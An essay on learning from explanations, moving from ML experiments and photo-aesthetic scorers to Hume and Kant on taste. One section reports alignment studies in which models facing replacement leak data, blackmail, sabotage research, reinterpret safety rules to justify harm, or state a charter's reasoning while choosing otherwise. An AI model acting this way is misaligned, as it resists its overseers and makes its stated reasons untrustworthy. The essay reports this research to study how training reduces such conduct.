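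When the right and wrong comparisons always agree in training, a model that makes the wrong one still gets every answer right, so no errors correct it. A reader who understands "It depends only on the light" can rule out every other rule, but a network that has to learn the sentence's meaning from the same confounded photographs may never learn it. Hase and Bansal also tried explanations that listed only the two numbers to count. These failed even when the comparisons disagreed in training, because the model never learned what the extra numbers were for. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its writer does.

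### Three real datasets

The same system showed no statistically significant improvement on three existing datasets with explanations written by people. In the largest, e-SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence describes a baby who decides to play with a guitar, and the second is "A blonde baby." The right answer is that the second might or might not be true, and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." When the system was trained on all of the roughly 549,000 training examples, its accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them.

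In the other two datasets, SemEval and TACRED, the task is to identify how two things in a sentence are related, such as whether two people are married. On TACRED, doubling the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 without any explanations raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.3 points.

Hase and Bansal can't say exactly why the explanations failed, but they list six conditions for success and suspect that each dataset fails to meet at least one. An explanation must help the model infer something useful that it couldn't infer as well from the example alone. The explanation must also be relevant to other examples, the system must be able to find it, and the model must be able to interpret it. Finally, the part of the system that finds explanations must work fairly well before the part that uses them starts learning, and vice versa.

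The first condition may be the problem for e-SNLI, since RoBERTa had presumably learned in earlier training that not all babies are blonde. The other two datasets were weak in a different way, because people had explained only 203 examples in one and 169 in the other.

Hase and Bansal report that several groups had trained language models to write people's explanations as well as the answers, and that this had not made the answers more accurate. They find it surprising and possibly worrying that learning to write coherent explanations could have no effect on how well a model does the task.

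### Learning words and pixels together

A year later, researchers at DeepMind got large gains from using explanations as training targets. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents, programs that choose actions and learn from rewards. Each agent received only a pixel image of a simulated room with four objects, and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out.

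The objects differed in colour, texture, position, and either shape or size. Only one object was unique, and only in one respect. It might be the only green object among purple ones, while the textures, shapes and positions came in pairs. An agent that checked only three objects could easily mistake a paired feature for a unique one, because it might not have seen the matching object.

The agents began with no knowledge of language. While they learned the task, they also had to predict two kinds of sentence. One kind described an object when the agent came near it, for example as a red triangle with horizontal stripes, located in the corner. The other explained the result after the agent chose, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents didn't receive these sentences as input, so they didn't need them in the test.

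In a two-dimensional room, agents that learned to predict the sentences chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 62% for agents trained on rewards alone. In a three-dimensional room, where an agent often had to remember objects it could no longer see, the scores were 93% and 30%. Choosing at random would give 25%.

#### Confounded features

Lampinen and colleagues also built a version of the photograph problem. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture. Some agents had learned from rewards alone, and others had also predicted sentences that mentioned only one feature.

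| Feature | Choices that followed this feature, without explanations | Choices that followed it when explanations mentioned only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55% | 96% |
| Shape | 24% | 88% |
| Texture | 15% | 86% |

The rewards were the same in every case. Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, the easiest of the three features for such networks to detect. With explanations, they followed the explained feature more than 85% of the time, even though the test room was unlike any they had trained in.

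This worked even though the agents had to learn the words at the same time. The unique object always stood out in all three ways, but the combinations of colour and shape varied from room to room. A red object might be a triangle in one room and a square in another, so an agent could learn that "red" referred to the colour. The photograph learner lacks this kind of variation if warm light never appears without symmetry.

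In another experiment, the agents had a magic wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture in each of three practice rounds. Only one of these features earned rewards, and it changed between episodes, so an agent had to identify it before a final round. It could do this by making an object unique in one feature and checking whether choosing that object brought a reward, thereby creating the missing kinds of example itself. Agents trained with explanations succeeded in 97% of the easier episodes and 91% of the harder ones. Those trained without them succeeded in about 24%, no better than chance.

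### Why did predicting explanations help here?

A program wrote all the explanations from templates. It had access to the properties of every object and to the rule for rewards, so its sentences were always true and relevant, and always had the same form. People who explain why a sunset is beautiful don't have access to a rule like that.

Accuracy of this kind mattered. The benefit disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the sentences with random ones from the same templates. Sentences about the right room that ignored what the agent was doing helped somewhat in the simplest task, but not at all in the wand experiments. Having more to predict was also not enough to produce the benefit. Agents trained to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, still did poorly without explanations.

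The templates may partly explain why the agents gained where the language models hadn't. To predict "uniquely horizontal-striped", an agent has to detect the stripes and compare the objects, which is most of what it needs to find the odd one out. But a language model may be able to predict "Not all babies are blonde" from the answer and a familiar pattern of wording, without getting better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

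The agents also had more to learn than a pretrained language model, which can already detect many of the features that an explanation mentions. They started untrained and received a reward only after choosing an object. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations gave no advantage when only the two easiest features, position and colour, ever mattered, but agents trained with explanations learned substantially faster when only shape and texture mattered. The agents learned to predict the explanations well before they mastered the task, so the explanations could help them learn to detect the features they would need.

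Neither paper tested these possibilities against each other. If the agents gained mainly because they had no prior training, explanations of photographs might help less, because researchers usually start from networks that already recognise objects. Such a network may need explanations mainly to choose among features it already detects. The experiment with confounded features suggests that explanations can help with that choice too.

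Lampinen and colleagues also gave the explanations to some agents as inputs. This didn't help, and it worsened the performance of agents that also had to predict the explanations, perhaps because they could copy them from the input. Explanations did help as inputs in Hase and Bansal's study, but the task was different. Their model had only ten training sequences for each opening number, so it had difficulty classifying new sequences without looking something up, whereas Lampinen's agents had everything they needed in the room.

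### The same choices for different reasons

Language models have improved greatly since 2021. Hase and Bansal foresaw that better models would need explanations less because they would already have more knowledge, but would also learn more from each explanation because they would interpret it better. Some of the clearest recent evidence for the second effect comes from research on making models behave well.

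Several AI developers write a document, called a Model Spec or a constitution, that describes how their models should behave. They usually train a model to follow it using examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before those examples, after the model had learned to predict ordinary text. They trained it on many computer-written documents that discussed the rules in the spec and the reasons for them.

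They demonstrated the method with cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheaper, or because it is more American. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Then they trained both copies on the same cheese preferences.

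On subjects other than cheese, the first model favored more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese preferences were consistent with both values, much as the photographs were consistent with 64 rules, and the documents determined which value each model applied to new cases.

The documents discussed the values openly, but models trained only on them showed the values less strongly than models also trained on the cheese preferences. The examples and reasons together therefore had more effect than the reasons alone. In principle, the experiment worked equally well with either reason, though neither was the true explanation of anybody's taste. If the same method works for beauty, a model may learn to judge by whatever reason people give it, even if that reason is wrong.

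#### Reasons or more rules?

Li and colleagues also tested more serious behaviour. A model working as a company's email assistant discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secret data. For one model, training on the documents and then on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48%. For a newer model, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the documents and to 14% without them. With enough examples that included reasoning, the newer model did about as well without the documents as with them.

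To test whether the reasons themselves mattered, the researchers wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third split each rule into many detailed subrules. They made the second and third versions equally long and used the same amount of training text for all three.

Both longer versions led to less harmful behaviour than the short one, as the photograph example would suggest. "It depends only on the light" settles the six missing kinds of photograph at once, but so would six more detailed rules, one for each kind. An explanation has an advantage when nobody can list all the cases in advance.

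Training on reasons worked better than training on detailed rules at reducing one problem, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. The older model did this 20% of the time when trained on the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. The newer model's rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. People who know what a rule is for are also less likely to apply it in a way that defeats its purpose.

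### Demonstrations with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, more directly compared training on examples of good behaviour with and without reasons. The researchers started with a version of Claude that misbehaved in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the tests.

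They then produced new examples in the same kinds of situation, but gave the AI that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and leave important decisions to people. With these instructions, the AI was more likely to discuss its values and explain why it wouldn't misbehave. They removed the instructions before training, so Claude learned only from the responses. Training on the responses produced with the best set of instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%.

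The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the large difference must come from something other than the choices it made. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasons. That is plausible, but the instructions also called for honesty, openness and respect for rules, which may have changed the responses in other ways. A cleaner test would compare the same responses with and without the reasons.

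In another of their datasets, a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself is never tempted. Training on this advice reduced misconduct about as much, with a small fraction of the text. While preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. The first drafts also contained advice, and presumably reasons, so the quality of the reasons seems to matter, not just whether there are any.

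Li and colleagues' research also came partly from Anthropic, and language models wrote much of the training text in both projects. A developer testing its own methods on text from its own models may miss weaknesses that others would find. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work and that other companies may get different results.

### When examples contradict the explanation

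Outside researchers have since found that explanations can lose most of their influence when a few examples contradict them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about AIs that always chose the most profitable crew, and others on documents about AIs that followed a charter, which ignored cost and gave priority to qualified crews that had received less work that year. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

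As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the models did when the motives conflicted. Models trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on profit chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that clearly favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other models fell to 46%.

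This makes some sense, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and so didn't support one over the other. In the photograph example, a single beautiful picture in cold light would refute "It depends only on the light", even after many beautiful pictures that were warmly lit, symmetrical and uncluttered. But the documents were far longer than all the contradictory examples combined, so one might have hoped they would have more influence.

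The models trained on the charter described and endorsed it about as often after the contradictory examples as before. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model through rewards and had it write out its reasoning. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then chose the profitable crew anyway. A model's ability to repeat an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation guides its choices.

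Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had only read about. The charter had seven clauses, and the example decisions illustrated five of them. Training on the documents raised the rate at which one model followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and raised another model's rate from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so some of the apparent effect of explanation had come from examples inside the explanations.

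The researchers mostly used one simple invented setting and usually ran each version of an experiment only once. They also say that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. But others have found similar weaknesses. Baines and colleagues cite researchers at OpenAI who found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when a model was later trained to reason. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar two-stage method for Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that the second stage, training on conversations in which the model shows the desired traits, was effective at making the traits robust.

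This recent evidence all concerns conduct, and beauty is likely to be harder for at least two reasons. The people who write a charter decide what it requires, so their explanation of a rule is correct by definition, whereas someone who explains why a sunset is beautiful is trying to account for a reaction and may get it wrong. Contradictory examples would also be much more common than 2%, since voters in photography contests often disagree about the same picture. If a model is trained on both scores and explanations, as some models trained on aesthetic critiques are, its data would regularly include pictures that have everything one person praised but a low score from someone else.

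## What does a model learn from beauty scores?

Networks that judge photographs usually learn from scores alone. The standard source of scores is AVA, a collection of photographs from nearly 900 themed contests on one website for amateur photographers, released by Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin in 2012. Researchers at first counted a photograph as good if its average score was above 5, so the sunset with its 7.8 had the same label as a picture with 5.1. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin sorted 66.7% of photographs correctly using features they had designed by hand, and several networks have since passed 80%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the average photograph scores about 5.5, so a program that called every photograph good would probably be right well over half the time.

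### Predicting how people voted

Talebi and Milanfar's network, NIMA, predicts what share of voters chose each score. Its error measure, which compares running totals of the predicted and actual shares, is a version of the earth mover's distance. That distance is the least work needed to turn the predicted votes into the actual votes, where work is the share of votes moved multiplied by the number of points they move.

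Suppose people rated the sunset from 1 to 5:

| Score | Voters | Prediction | Running total, voters | Running total, prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predicted share of votes is 0.1 too high at 3 and 0.1 too low at 5. Moving that 0.1 by two points takes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units of work, which is also the sum of the last column. Training uses the squared version given earlier, which makes the weights easier to adjust. For this example, the squared version gives √(0.02/5), or about 0.06.

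Suppose half the voters gave the sunset a 1 and the other half gave it a 5. A network that predicts that everyone gave it a 3 gets the average right, but every predicted vote would have to move two points to match the real ones, so the training error is about 0.45. If the network were trained only on averages, the same prediction would have an error of zero.

On photographs outside its training set, the best version of NIMA was off by about half a point per vote on AVA's ten-point scale. Its predicted averages correlated at 0.64 with the real ones. It was much worse at predicting how much voters disagreed, with a correlation of 0.23 for the standard deviation of their scores.

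Talebi and Milanfar suggest that disagreement among voters is a sign of an unconventional picture. One photograph from a contest named "Best of 2007" averaged 6.36 with a standard deviation of 1.04, so most voters thought it fairly good. A photograph from the "Travel" contest averaged 2.62 with a standard deviation of 2.15, so a few people must have liked it far more than the rest. If Talebi and Milanfar are right, NIMA learned a fair amount about what most voters like but much less about which pictures divide them.

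### A formula for liking paintings

It is hard to tell from NIMA's weights which features of a picture led to its score. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, tried a formula that anyone can read. They asked 1,359 people online to rate how much they liked about 60 paintings each, and seven people in a laboratory to do the same for all 1,001. The paintings included impressionist, cubist and abstract works.

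The researchers then described each painting using 13 features. Nine were low-level features that a program can measure, such as contrast, blur and the size of the largest segment. People with experience of art judged the other four: how concrete or abstract the painting was, how dynamic, how warm or cold, and whether its emotional tone was positive or negative. Emotional tone differs from liking, since someone can love Munch's *The Scream* even though its tone is negative.

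The formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a painting of our sunset scores 0.8 for concreteness and 0.5 for emotional tone. For someone whose weights are 0.6 and 0.2, these features contribute 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58 to the predicted liking. For someone who prefers abstract art, with weights of −0.5 and 0.4, they contribute −0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20. The painting's features are the same for both people, so the formula represents their difference in taste through the weights.

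When the researchers fitted the formula's weights to six of the seven people in the laboratory, it predicted the remaining person's ratings better than chance, whichever person they left out. Weights fitted to the online ratings also predicted the ratings of everyone in the laboratory. The researchers then collected ratings of 716 AVA photographs from 382 new people. Using only the low-level features, a formula fitted to ratings of the photographs predicted ratings of the paintings, and vice versa. People evidently share at least some preferences that apply to both paintings and photographs.

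The online participants fell into three groups. The largest (78%) tended to like scenery and impressionism, another 15% liked abstract art and fields of colour, and 7% liked dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. The formula also predicted differences in liking within each genre, so its success didn't come only from knowing which kind of art people preferred.

Iigaya and colleagues think the brain forms these judgements in a similar way, by breaking a picture into features and adding up their values. They scanned six people who each rated 1,000 paintings. Areas at the start of the visual system mostly tracked low-level features, areas further along tracked more of the high-level ones, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex rose with liking. These results fit the theory but don't establish it. The visual system would presumably track contrast whether or not contrast affected liking.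 A formula can also predict a judgement without describing how anyone reaches it, just as floor area and location predict house prices quite well even though few buyers add them up.

The researchers also took a network that had learned only to recognise objects and trained its last three layers on the average ratings. It predicted liking too, and its internal numbers contained information about the features in the formula. The researchers could even predict people's ratings from the layers they had left unchanged, and the later layers gave better predictions. So the network could already detect most of what matters, and mainly had to learn from the ratings which of the things it detected go with liking.

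### What does an average hide?

John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, accepts that the model didn't capture part of each person's taste. He suggests in Caltech's *Computers predict people's tastes in art* that this part may depend on what a painting means to someone and on their past experiences. Models may also miss more of people's taste in art than in other things they see. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports that visual features predicted how beautiful people found two films from moment to moment, even for viewers whose ratings the model hadn't used. But predictions across viewers were less accurate for *Loving Vincent*, the more artistic of the two.

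Philosophers have long debated whether an average score reflects anything more than the people who voted. Kant held that calling a thing beautiful implies that everyone else should agree, and that people disagree because personal interests, such as a desire to own the thing, distort their judgment. If he is right, averaging many votes might cancel out those interests and leave something close to the correct verdict. Feminist philosophers reply that supposedly universal standards of taste have reflected the people with the power to set them. Edmund Burke, for example, linked light skin with beauty.

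Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested this dispute experimentally in *Correct for Whom*. On the Kantian view, they reasoned, average scores should fit everyone about equally well, and people's interests should explain the exceptions. On the feminist view, the scores should fit some people better than others, in ways that a list of measurable features can't explain. They showed pairs of pictures from AADB, an existing collection of scored photographs, to 165 new people, who chose the picture they enjoyed more in each pair or said they had no preference.

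The researchers calculated new scores from these choices, which had a correlation of only 0.27 with the old ones. The old scores correctly predicted 42.7% of people's answers on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three possible outcomes. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 29% to 57.5%. Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict who would agree with the old scores. People were more likely to agree with them on some animal pictures and less likely to on pictures with rifles or military uniforms.

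Goree and colleagues conclude that the feminist critique largely holds, but this part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They tested the scores on about 80 pairs per person. Even if the scores had suited everyone equally well, chance would have produced differences between people, just as 80 tosses of a fair coin don't always give 40 heads. With 165 people and an average of 42.7%, chance alone would put the lowest result at around 28% and the highest at around 57%, almost exactly what they found. The low correlation is also partly noise, since a typical picture appeared in only about three comparisons.

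A Kantian could also reply that enjoying something is different from judging it beautiful. The researchers asked people what they enjoyed because they thought "aesthetic" was too vague. One participant explained, "I always pick the dogs", which Kant would have called an interest.

The result of their personalisation test is harder to dismiss. They used each person's answers to 20 pairs to adjust a scoring network to that person's taste. Average accuracy barely changed, but its standard deviation between people doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Luck can explain most of the original spread but not the increase, so the adjustment must have made predictions more accurate for some people and less accurate for others.

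One obstacle to learning a person's taste is that people use rating scales inconsistently. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, therefore trained a network on comparisons. It gives each painting a value, and its error for a pair is

max(0, 1 − d),

where d is the value of the preferred painting minus the value of the other. If someone prefers the sunset to a harbour and the network gives them 2.3 and 1.9, d is 0.4 and the error is 0.6. The error reaches zero once the sunset is ahead by a full point. The network never receives a rating, but it came close to one trained on ratings directly. In a small survey, comparisons also took people about 11 seconds per item, compared with 27 for ratings.

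The researchers derived their training pairs from five people's existing ratings of 477 paintings, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking people to compare paintings directly would reveal their taste more accurately. Average ratings were much easier to predict than individual ones. A network trained on ratings predicted the average beauty rating of abstract paintings with a correlation of 0.65. Predictions for any one rater were significantly worse, whether the network had learned from that person's ratings or from the other four people's.

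Bethi and colleagues think noise and too little data are the likely causes. If each person's ratings are off by about a point at random, the average of five people's ratings is off by less than half a point, so averages are easier to predict even if everyone has the same taste. We therefore can't tell from a low score for predicting individuals how much of their taste is their own.

### Shortcuts

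A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answers in the training data but isn't what the answers are supposed to measure. A network might learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Photography contests could easily produce shortcuts. Suppose experienced photographers compose their pictures carefully and also sharpen them, while beginners do neither. Sharpness will then correlate with high scores even if voters care only about composition, and a network may learn to give sharp pictures high scores because sharpness is easier to detect than composition.

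The contest themes may also affect the scores. A voter may mark down a lovely sunset because the theme was "Travel", but NIMA receives the picture without the theme, so it can't distinguish a low score for poor photography from a low score for not fitting the contest.

Talebi and Milanfar found that NIMA tends to give higher scores to pictures with high contrast and boosted detail. They produced 726 versions of each of several photographs, with different amounts of detail, shadow and brightness, and used NIMA to choose the best. They regard its choices as improvements, and another collection, in which people compared altered versions of the same photographs, gives some support for this. One picture there scored 6.80 and 6.69 when its contrast was stretched, but 4.83 and 3.88 when its contrast was reduced.

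So contrast may be a shortcut, or it may be part of what people like. Anyone can check whether a picture contains a cow, but the only check on beauty is more votes, from other people and on other pictures. When Talebi and Milanfar tested NIMA, trained on AVA, on photographs taken with mobile devices and rated by other people, the correlation was 0.55, not far below its 0.64 on AVA. A version trained on the mobile photographs reached 0.70 on pictures of the same kind but only 0.24 on AVA, which has more than 200 times as many examples. What the network learned from AVA therefore applies to more than one website. However, Goree and colleagues cite earlier work in which Goree argues that AVA, AADB and a similar collection capture one style that is common on photo-sharing sites, not aesthetic quality in general.

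Shortcuts matter more when a program uses the score as a goal. *Automated Deep Photo Style Transfer* (2019) describes a program that gives one photograph the style of another. Part of the error it tries to reduce is

10 − NIMA's score,

so a picture with a score of 7.8 adds 2.2 to the error, before weighting. Here NIMA's weights stay fixed and the picture changes instead, in whatever direction raises the score. If extra contrast earns points, the program has a reason to add contrast whether or not people would like the result.

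Developers of image generators also use aesthetic scorers to choose training pictures and to reward the generator for its output. A scorer that overvalued contrast would select too many high-contrast pictures, and a generator trained on them would tend to produce more. If people posted those pictures online and other developers collected them, the preference could spread well beyond the voters who started it.

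### One glance or many?

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look before Learning to Like*, object that scorers process a whole picture at once. People's eyes move across it, and a good composition guides them. The sunset comment describes something like this when it mentions the boat that gives the eye somewhere to rest. Yu and colleagues argue that existing scorers rely too much on recognising objects, such as a sunset or a dog, and too little on how a picture is arranged.

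Their alternative, AestheticNet, combines CLIP's image encoder with a second encoder trained on records of where people looked in 109 pictures. The second encoder learned the same way CLIP did, but with eye movements in place of captions. The combined network then learned to predict the scores of 71,741 AVA photographs.

On 17,936 other AVA photographs, AestheticNet's predictions had a correlation of 0.747 with people's average scores, compared with 0.617 for CLIP alone. The gains were especially large for still lifes and architecture, where arrangement matters a great deal. The researchers also attached the gaze encoder to existing systems in a simpler way:

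| System | Alone | With the gaze encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.559 | 0.635 |
| NIMA | 0.584 | 0.625 |
| CLIP | 0.617 | 0.737 |
| HyperIQA | 0.629 | 0.684 |
| Q-Align | 0.878 | 0.879 |

Q-Align, a large vision-language model from 2024, hardly improved. But its high score isn't a fair comparison because its developers had trained it on all of AVA, including the test photographs.

Eye movements may not have caused the other gains. The second encoder had already learned a lot from images before it received any gaze records, and Yu and colleagues did not test what it would have added without them. When they switched off the gaze part of the finished AestheticNet, the correlation fell to 0.682, still well above CLIP's 0.617, so about half of the improvement remained. AestheticNet also takes in each new photograph all at once, as NIMA does. At most, it has learned to predict where people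 would look from gaze records for 109 pictures.

### If the verdicts are right, what is missing?

Defenders of beauty scores can point out that we often judge people's taste by their verdicts. If a friend reliably picks out the photographs that other people will love, we say she has a good eye, even if she can't explain her choices. So if a network predicts verdicts on new works, anyone who thinks it has missed something about beauty should have to show what it has missed.

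In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on research by Iigaya and colleagues, Zhang and Kreiman expect sceptics to say that machines lack sentience and have no preferences of their own. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the network would misjudge any picture. Zhang and Kreiman's own reservation is that the network needed examples people had rated. A defender of the network can accept this too, because people may also learn some of their taste from parents, teachers and social media.

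A better answer is that it depends on how much the new works differ from the training examples. If warm light, symmetry and an uncluttered frame still go together in the new photographs, all 64 rules from the earlier example will predict the verdicts equally well. Only pictures that have some of these features without the others can show which rule a network has learned. Iigaya and colleagues' formula took a step in that direction by predicting ratings of paintings from ratings of photographs.

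The defender can then ask for more scores. Thirteen yes-or-no features give 2¹³ = 8,192 kinds of picture to rate, but a formula that adds features up needs far fewer ratings, because it has only one weight to learn for each feature. However, this formula assumes that a feature has the same effect in every picture. The dark boat in the sunset doesn't fit that assumption, because it helps by being the only one, and a dozen boats might make the beach look crowded.

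A deep network can learn that the effect of a boat depends on the rest of the scene if its training pictures include enough empty beaches, crowded beaches and beaches with a single boat. To test this, researchers could add boats to a sunset picture or remove them, then ask new voters to score each version. If the network's scores rose and fell with the voters', it would have learned much of what the comment about the boat could teach, without reading it.

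## Can reasons convey that something is beautiful?

The person who commented on the dark boat was writing for people who could see the photograph. Suppose Anna looks at the photograph, reads the comment and still finds the photograph dull. Ben reads the same comment but has never seen the photograph. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a critic's reasons could show Anna that she is wrong, or only help her to look again. They disagree just as much about what the comment could do for Ben.

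### Hume's key

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to reconcile two common opinions. One is that beauty exists only in the mind, so nobody's feeling about a poem can be mistaken. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal was the same kind of mistake as thinking a molehill is as high as a mountain.

Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling, but he thought that certain qualities in objects naturally produce it, and that some people are better than others at detecting those qualities. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Similarly,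 a photography judge might complain of a crooked horizon that nobody else notices, and a ruler might then show that it slopes by half a degree.

The key proves that the two men described the wine correctly, but not that the wine was good or that a taste of iron makes wine worse. To settle those questions, Hume relies on general rules of art, which people discover by observing what has pleased in many countries and ages. People can also use a rule to argue with a bad critic, by illustrating it with poems he already enjoys and then showing that it applies to the poem he dismisses. Hume says the critic must then conclude that the fault lies in himself.

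If Anna admires other photographs in which one dark shape steadies a bright scene, this argument might convince her that she is missing something in the sunset, even if she still doesn't enjoy it. But Hume also observes that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can relish a fine stroke once somebody points it out, so the comment might lead her to enjoy the picture.

Hume says that the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have strong sense and delicate feeling, have practised on one kind of art and compared many examples of it, and are free from prejudice. *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste* (Friday, 1998) notes that Hume's essay seems to offer several standards, including rules, an ideal spectator and the test of time, though it suggests that there is only one. Interpreters still disagree about which one Hume meant.

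Hume's theory looks circular. If good pictures are the ones good critics admire, and we recognise good critics by their admiration for good pictures, we have no way to find either. Hume replies that whether someone has good sense, delicacy and an open mind is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This works well for some marks of a good critic, since we can find out how many photographs she has studied and test whether she notices crooked horizons. It works less well for comparison, because to check that she has compared excellent works with mediocre ones, someone must already know which are which.

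The test of time identifies some excellent works without the help of any living critic. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and he still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later, when nobody had any reason to flatter or envy him. One objection is that schools decided which poems to preserve and taught each generation to admire them.

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson thinks another problem is more serious than circularity. If Anna already gets plenty of pleasure from pictures that ideal critics think mediocre, why should she care what they enjoy? He answers that critics who appreciate the works that have lasted are good guides to other works that would reward her more. Hume himself didn't expect everyone's tastes to converge. He thought a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being at fault.

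### Why a vote can't settle it

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant also held that judgements of beauty rest on pleasure, but he denied that any rule or jury could settle them. Suppose a hundred people praise a poem you don't enjoy. Kant thinks their praise can make you doubt your taste but can never prove your judgement wrong. You might doubt your eyes in the same way if you saw a wood in the distance and everyone else saw a town, but in that case other people's reports can be good enough evidence to settle what is there.

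Kant doesn't think rules can settle the question either. If someone showed him that a poem he disliked obeyed every rule of the most famous critics, he would sooner conclude that the rules were mistaken, or didn't apply, than let them decide for him. He compares the critic to a cook who lists the ingredients of a dish. You may like every ingredient, but you still have to taste the dish. On this view, Hume's argument with the bad critic shows less than Hume thought. Anna may like dark boats, wet sand and orange skies, but she can't conclude from the argument that she will like this combination.

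Kant held that "All tulips are beautiful" is a generalisation from many judgements of taste, each about a single tulip, and is not itself a judgement of taste.

If beauty depends so much on one's own pleasure, it is puzzling that people expect others to agree about it. Nobody expects agreement about a flower's smell, which delights one person and gives another a headache. Kant says the difference lies in the source of the pleasure. In ordinary perception, the imagination gathers what the senses provide, and the understanding brings it under a concept such as "boat". When we find something beautiful, the two work together freely without settling on a concept, and we feel their harmony as pleasure. Everyone capable of ordinary knowledge must have both powers, related in much the same way, or people couldn't share what they know. So if my pleasure comes only from this harmony, and not from some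 private interest, I can expect everyone to share it.

The argument has a gap, because even if two people have the same mental powers, different pictures might bring those powers into harmony in each of them. It may also prove too much, because if the same cooperation makes all knowledge possible, it isn't obvious why we don't find beauty in everything we recognise. Kant admits that people can easily misjudge particular cases, for example by mistaking charm for beauty. Even if he is right that Anna may demand agreement, she can't use his argument to check her verdict on the sunset.

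Kant still thought people could learn taste from others. A young poet may insist that his poem is beautiful, whatever his friends and the public think, and change his mind years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement. Kant says that taste needs examples of lasting work more than any other ability does. These examples should prompt the poet to look for himself, since he gains nothing by merely copying other people's admiration.

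### Isenberg on what a critic's reason does

Critics give reasons all the time, so they presumably achieve something by it. In *Critical Communication*, an essay of 1949, the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg considered a common theory of how their reasons work. It divides criticism into a verdict, a reason and a norm, a general rule that connects the two. One of his examples was a critic's description of El Greco's painting *The Burial of the Count of Orgaz*:

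| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | This is a good painting |
| Reason | The outline of the brightly lit figures in the foreground rises and falls like a wave |
| Norm | Any painting with an outline like that is better for it |

The argument depends on the norm, because without it the wavy outline has no bearing on the verdict. But hardly anyone believes the norm. Many bad paintings have wavy outlines, and nobody thinks this makes them slightly less bad. So either the critic gave a terrible argument, or he was doing something other than arguing.

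Isenberg thought the critic was instead telling the viewer where to look and what to look for. On its own, "like a wave" fits countless shapes. A viewer who reads it in front of the painting uses it to follow a line up over one figure, down between the two saints who lower the body, and up again. She then notices a quality in that particular line for which there is no exact word, and what she sees completes the meaning of the critic's phrase. Isenberg concluded that criticism tries to bring people to perceive the same thing, after which they may or may not share the critic's feeling and verdict.

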